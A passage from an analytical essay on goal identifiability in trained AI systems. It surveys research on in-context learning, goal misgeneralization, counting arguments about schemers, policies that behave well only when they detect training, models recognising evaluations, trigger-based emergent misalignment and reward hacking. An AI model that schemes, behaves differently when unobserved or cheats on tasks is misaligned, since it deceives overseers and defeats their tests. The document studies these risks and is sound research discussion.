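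The theorem also excludes the ambiguity in the film and restaurant reviews. It requires a divergence between tasks of more than $\log(1/c_1c_2)$, where $c_1\le1$ measures how nearly independent the examples are, and the lemma behind it requires eight times as much. If two tasks have the same inputs and differ only in a one-token label, their divergence is always below $\log(1/c_2)$, so the theorem never covers them. The guarantee applies to tasks that the inputs help to distinguish, which is why it holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped.

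A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), reports a later bound of $\log(N)/\tau$ on the error, where $N$ is the number of components in the mixture and $\tau$ is the length of the context. A mixture of a million components needs only twice as much context as a mixture of a thousand to get the same bound.

### Which task models chose

In January 2023, Si and colleagues measured the feature preferences of two GPT-3 models, davinci and text-davinci-002. OpenAI had also trained the second to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples that fitted two features equally well. They then tested the models on 1,200 cases where the two features implied different answers. Because ambiguous examples leave the prior unchanged, the models' answers indicate which feature had the higher prior probability.

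Davinci and text-davinci-002 both strongly favored sentiment over features such as length or punctuation. They differed when the standard task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the alternative was to tell government documents from fiction. Davinci's answers followed the genre in 88% of cases, compared with 29% for text-davinci-002. Instruction training may have caused this reversal, but the two models' pretraining data also differed.

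Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the alternative feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed it in the sentence task.

| Change to the prompt | Genre | Length | Negation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Labels that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long" | 96% | 23% | 34% | 36% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 71% | 34% | 63% | 35% |
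| An explanation after each example | 76% | 54% | 44% | 42% |
| Eight of the 16 examples replaced by separating ones | 66% | 40% | 35% | 52% |

Eight separating examples, each nine times more likely under the intended task, should multiply the odds of that task by about 43 million. In the experiment, they raised the use of length only from 27% to 40% and had almost no effect for negation. This result is consistent with the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner that expected very unreliable labels would respond as weakly. But it shows that a user could not rely on a few separating examples to correct this model.

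*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared how people and language models handle ambiguous tasks. Each test sentence had two features, such as whether it mentioned an animal and whether it mentioned an outdoor place, and only one determined the correct label. In the first experiment, each prompt contained two examples that didn't show which feature mattered, plus an instruction that either named the feature or withheld it. Each model received 720 prompts of each kind. When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. When it named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and the only models that came close were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

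The second experiment replaced the instruction with up to 20 examples. If the two features vary independently, each example after the first has a 50% chance of resolving the ambiguity, so the task has about a 0.2% chance of still being ambiguous after ten examples. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, but every model did much worse than an ideal learner that answers perfectly once the examples resolve the ambiguity.

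Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks. The fine-tuned model did about as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous prompts brought no improvement. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to make better use of separating examples, at least among tasks as similar as these.

These results come from early models, and the models of 2025 and 2026 may have quite different preferences. Si and colleagues cite two 2023 papers which found that the ability to follow examples that contradict a model's prior associations emerges with scale. Both experiments behind these results also scored only labels, so a model could not improve its score by asking which task the user meant. Asking can still be the best response. If there is a 69% probability that the user meant topic, acting on topic carries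 a 31% risk of doing the wrong task, so asking is worthwhile if it is less than 31% as bad as that mistake.

### Tasks that pretraining never contained

If the prior gave probability only to pretraining tasks, a model could never learn a new task from its prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using transformers that learned to predict a number from eight others. Each task was a list of eight weights, and each prompt contained up to 16 noisy examples. Every pretraining prompt used a task from a fixed set of $M$ tasks.

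The researchers compared the networks with two ideal learners. One has a prior limited to the $M$ pretraining tasks, and the other, ridge regression, has a Gaussian prior over all possible weights. Suppose the task is one-dimensional, pretraining contains only lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and the prompt comes from a line with a slope of 1.8. Given enough examples, the first learner settles on 1, the nearest slope in its prior, while the second approaches 1.8.

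With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the networks behaved like the first learner and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of longer pretraining changed at a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (about 16,000 and 33,000). Below it, more pretraining on the same tasks generally made the networks more like the first learner. Above it, more pretraining made them more like ridge regression, even though the first learner would have had a lower pretraining loss.

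Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the prior that the pretraining tasks define, though it is still close to Bayesian inference with a broader prior. The threshold was lower for a smaller network and for a network trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. So even a complete list of the pretraining tasks would not be enough to work out which prior a model uses.

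### Whether the predictions fit any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, make a more basic objection, that the predictions of language models don't fit any prior at all. Their argument concerns exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. A Bayesian learner that treats data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale property:

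$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every }k>0$$

Given the first $n$ results in an exchangeable sequence, a Bayesian learner must make the same forecast for the next result as for any later one. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees seven heads in ten tosses. Its probability of heads on the next toss is $8/12$, or $2/3$. If it simulates that toss, its forecast for the following one becomes $9/13$ after heads and $8/13$ after tails. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still $\tfrac23\times\tfrac9{13}+\tfrac13\times\tfrac8{13}=\tfrac23$. A model that moved to 0.75 after heads and 0.6 after tails would average 0.7, so conditioning on its own simulated data would have changed its forecast.

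Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of synthetic data. The property held when a model generated short continuations, but its forecasts drifted in longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

One reply is that a Bayesian learner need not treat examples as exchangeable. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, word order matters in every pretraining document, so exact inference can give different answers when a prompt's examples are reordered. In their tests, reordering the same four examples changed a small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The martingale tests therefore don't rule out this form of the Bayesian account. They do count against the simpler calculation that gave 69%, because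 a real model's answer may depend on where the separating example appears in the prompt. This dependence is a defect for a user who knows that the order is irrelevant.

The dispute continued in *AutoElicit* (2024), which cites a framework by Dalal and Misra suggesting that in-context learning is consistent with Bayesian learning. *AutoElicit* also treats this as a question to test for each task, by checking whether a model's predictions before and after seeing the examples are related as Bayes' rule requires.

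### Correcting the task at run time

A user who sees a model sorting reviews by the wrong feature can add an example to the prompt that distinguishes it from the intended one, whereas the designer of a corner-seeking mouse has to change the mazes and retrain it. But the user's correction applies only within that prompt, and the next user starts from the same prior. Training produces this prior, which is not observed directly, and tests can reveal it only for the candidates that someone thinks to compare, as with the goals of trained agents.

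## What the formal models leave out

Most theorems about goal identifiability describe an idealized system with one stable goal, defined over variables that its designer also uses. Real networks often differ from this ideal. The theorems also usually establish which goals training could produce, but not how likely each one is.

### An agent with two proxies

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the game where the coin always lay at the right end of the level. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from the current situation. Training used the critic's estimates to measure whether the actor's moves turned out better or worse than expected.

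The researchers tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without the coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before it. An actor that shared the critic's proxy would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

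The agent's "goal" therefore depends on which component we examine. Only the actor affects the trained agent's moves during play, so the agent's goal, defined by its behaviour, is to move right. If a developer used the same critic to choose between planned routes, the agent would stop at the wall. The critic's proxy would also affect further training, because the critic influences which moves training reinforces. Even if the critic had learned the intended goal, the actor might not have.

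A single component may also lack a single goal. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests, and a corner of the screen displayed the keys they already had. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the displayed keys. The goal "collect as many keys as possible" describes most of its behaviour but doesn't explain this attempt. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which a general planner serves a separate goal, from a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of habits and heuristics. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may outperform one who reasons through every trade, but those rules could fail in another market.

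The consistent preferences of Brown and Young's agents suggest that one stable goal can still be a good approximation, though the tests covered only choices between two objects in a small maze. Carlsmith also expects systems that must handle many kinds of task to rely more on explicit reasoning, which would make the approximation better for them.

### Counting the goals that fit

A version space can contain far more bad goals than good ones, and some people conclude that training will probably produce a bad one. The best-known argument of this kind concerns schemers, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later for themselves or other AI systems.

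Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming needs a goal closely tied to that reward to do well in training. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because doing well in training would preserve its chance to pursue that goal. More goals therefore lead to good performance with scheming than without it. According to the strict counting argument, this means training will probably select a schemer.

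Carlsmith hesitates over this inference because it treats every model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing that Bob had Chinese food for dinner because there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, when Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, on which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

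Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, with 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they cite, a network trained on 992 of these pairs. A rule that fits those 992 can give any answer to each of the others, so if all such rules were equally likely, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. But networks trained on this task generalize to new problems.

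A network can represent solutions that fit the training data but fail on new cases. The essay describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to reach such solutions. They found many such solutions close to the path of ordinary training, but ordinary training still ended at a network with 98.5% accuracy on new cases.

The result of assigning equal probabilities also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside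 the circle. Goals have the same problem. If the candidates are "cheese" and "corner", each gets a probability of 1/2. Splitting "corner" into "arrive at the corner" and "stay in the corner" lowers the probability of "cheese" to 1/3, although the training hasn't changed.

Counting makes sense once a measure assigns each candidate a weight. One reply beneath the essay points out that simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. Suppose a network has ten parameters, each either 0 or 1. If a rule requires particular values for only three of them, the other seven can vary, so $2^7=128$ settings produce it. Only one setting produces a rule that requires particular values for all ten. A setting drawn at random would be 128 times as likely to produce the simpler rule, so counting settings instead of functions need not imply that networks fail to generalize.

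Carlsmith discusses evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2020) that, in some contexts, training behaves roughly as if it drew random initial weights again and again until a set fitted the data. If this were exactly true, the probability of a goal $g$ given training data $D$ would be

$$P(g\mid D)=\frac{\mu(\text{weights that fit }D\text{ and pursue }g)}{\mu(\text{weights that fit }D)}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of initial weights. But Carlsmith's own guess is that the order in which training builds a model's abilities also matters, and in that case the formula fails. Training many networks and recording what each one pursues, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with small maze agents, doesn't depend on it.

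Experiments on small agents suggest that training strongly favours some candidates over others. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it in new levels. As another comment on the essay points out, a vast number of policies would fit those few levels without seeking coins in general, but the agents didn't learn them.

These agents can't scheme, however, so their success provides little evidence about networks that can. A measure that favoured simplicity might even favour schemers, because they can have very simple goals. But scheming takes extra reasoning, and Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs the advantage of simpler goals. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, but refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish such a low one,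 and they only briefly sketch the evidence that training is biased against schemers.

### Telling training from deployment

Suppose every training situation has some recognizable mark that deployment situations lack. Let $c(s)=1$ when the mark is present and 0 otherwise. A policy could then pursue the intended goal $U$ in training and any other goal $\tilde U$ in deployment:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_U(a\mid s)&\text{if }c(s)=1\\ \pi_{\tilde U}(a\mid s)&\text{if }c(s)=0\end{cases}$$

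In training, this policy behaves exactly like $\pi_U$, so no amount of training data can rule it out. More varied mazes don't help if they all carry the mark. An adversary that chooses mazes by regret doesn't help either, because it can't produce a maze without the mark. Testing copies of a model has the same limitation if the model can recognize the tests.

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows that a model can recognize tests when asked, but not that it behaves differently because of them. Newer models may be better at recognizing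 tests.

The conditional policy always fits the data, but that doesn't make it likely. If the mark never varies in training, no reward depends on responding to it. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues.

A model that can reason about its situation wouldn't need a ready-made response to a particular mark, though, because it could work out whether it was in training. Carlsmith therefore sees value in shaping a model's goals before it understands its situation. He also warns that a model trained to predict text may already be close to that understanding. Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from deployment by building them from records of real use.

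### Concepts that only one side has

Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent and its developers agree on which variables exist, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. Without these assumptions, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. Suppose a designer asks a maze agent whether an object is yellow, but the agent represents only the object's brightness in the green channel. The agent can't distinguish yellow from green, so neither "yes" nor "no" would express anything it believes.

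Belrose and Pope discuss a similar puzzle about frogs, raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but the small black dots in its habitat are usually flies. It eats equally well whether it aims at flies or at dots, so natural selection cannot favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no precise target, because "fly" and "dot" are human descriptions of a regularity in its behaviour. In their view, a system only needs to behave well in every situation it is likely to meet. That standard is reasonable when someone can list those situations, but goal misgeneralization is a concern mainly when nobody can list them.

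The assumption of shared variables matters more for guarantees than for Lemma 1, which concludes that training may produce the wrong goal. Concepts that the designer lacks can only add candidates to the version space, so they don't weaken that conclusion. But Friedl and colleagues' proof that honest and truthful answers coincide for capable, well-informed agents works only if a question means the same thing to the agent and to the person asking.

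### A result that theory allowed but did not predict

As Brown and Young note, developers intend some stages of training to shape the values of leading AI systems. The formal models predict little about how a further stage of training will affect those values.

Emergent misalignment is one example. In a 2025 paper of that name, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

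Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to other questions almost exclusively when the trigger was present, much like the conditional policy above.

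This outcome is consistent with identifiability theory. "Write insecure code when asked for code" and "act maliciously towards users" both fit the 6,000 examples, and the fine-tuning data contained no questions that would distinguish them. But the theory gave no reason to expect the broader behaviour, and experts surveyed before publication failed to predict it.

Bayes' rule can explain in hindsight why the two datasets had different effects. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that it is playing a malicious assistant, who would write insecure code 90% of the time, while an ordinary assistant would do so 1% of the time. A single insecure example raises the probability of malice to about 48%. If the request mentions a security class, both assistants would write insecure code, so the probability stays at 1%. But the same calculation implies that malice should be practically certain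 after a handful of examples. The real model was trained on 6,000, and about 80% of its answers to the selected questions were still not misaligned.

Later experiments produced emergent misalignment in other ways. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on data such as bad medical advice and found misalignment in up to 40% of responses. The effect also appeared in a model with only 500 million parameters. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the broader misalignment, though the model still cheated.

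In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) investigated why models learn the broad behaviour rather than the narrow one. They trained a model to give bad advice in only one field by penalizing changes to its answers on other subjects. The narrow solution therefore exists, but the broad one achieved a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances. These results provide evidence about inductive bias that counting candidate goals does not, although they came after the broad behaviour had already surprised researchers. They also mostly concern models' written answers to questions, which are weaker evidence of a goal than competent action over many steps.

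### Looking inside the network

Two policies that behave identically in training may compute their actions differently. A model that checks for signs of a test before it acts must perform a computation that a model without this check doesn't, so examining the network could distinguish them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal feature associated with toxic characters that helped predict whether a model would show emergent misalignment. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how misaligned the model's answers were. This intervention is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

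Working out what a feature represents raises the identification problem again. If a researcher trains a probe to find where a network represents the cheese, but uses only mazes with the cheese in the corner, the probe could succeed by detecting the corner. Testing it on mazes with the cheese elsewhere would reveal the mistake, but the mouse's behaviour in those mazes would also reveal its goal. Even with those mazes, an internal quantity that is high near the corner could be a reward that the rest of the network maximizes or a cost that it minimizes, as in the problem of separating a planner from its reward. Two networks with nearly identical outputs can also have very different internal representations.

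Some methods also give less information than they seem to. Langosco and colleagues mapped the pixels where slight changes most affected the critic's estimate. The map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which would be compatible with a critic that valued both. But comparing images with and without the coin showed that the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate.

Even an explicit internal objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate $N$ treatment plans, estimates the risk of a malpractice lawsuit from each, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If $N$ is small, the chosen plan mostly reflects the sensible plans the language model tends to generate. If $N$ is enormous, the system finds plans that exploit errors in the estimates, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating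 room and never operate. To predict the system's behaviour, a researcher who found the risk estimator and labelled it "avoid lawsuits" would still need to know which plans the language model tends to generate and where the estimator goes wrong.
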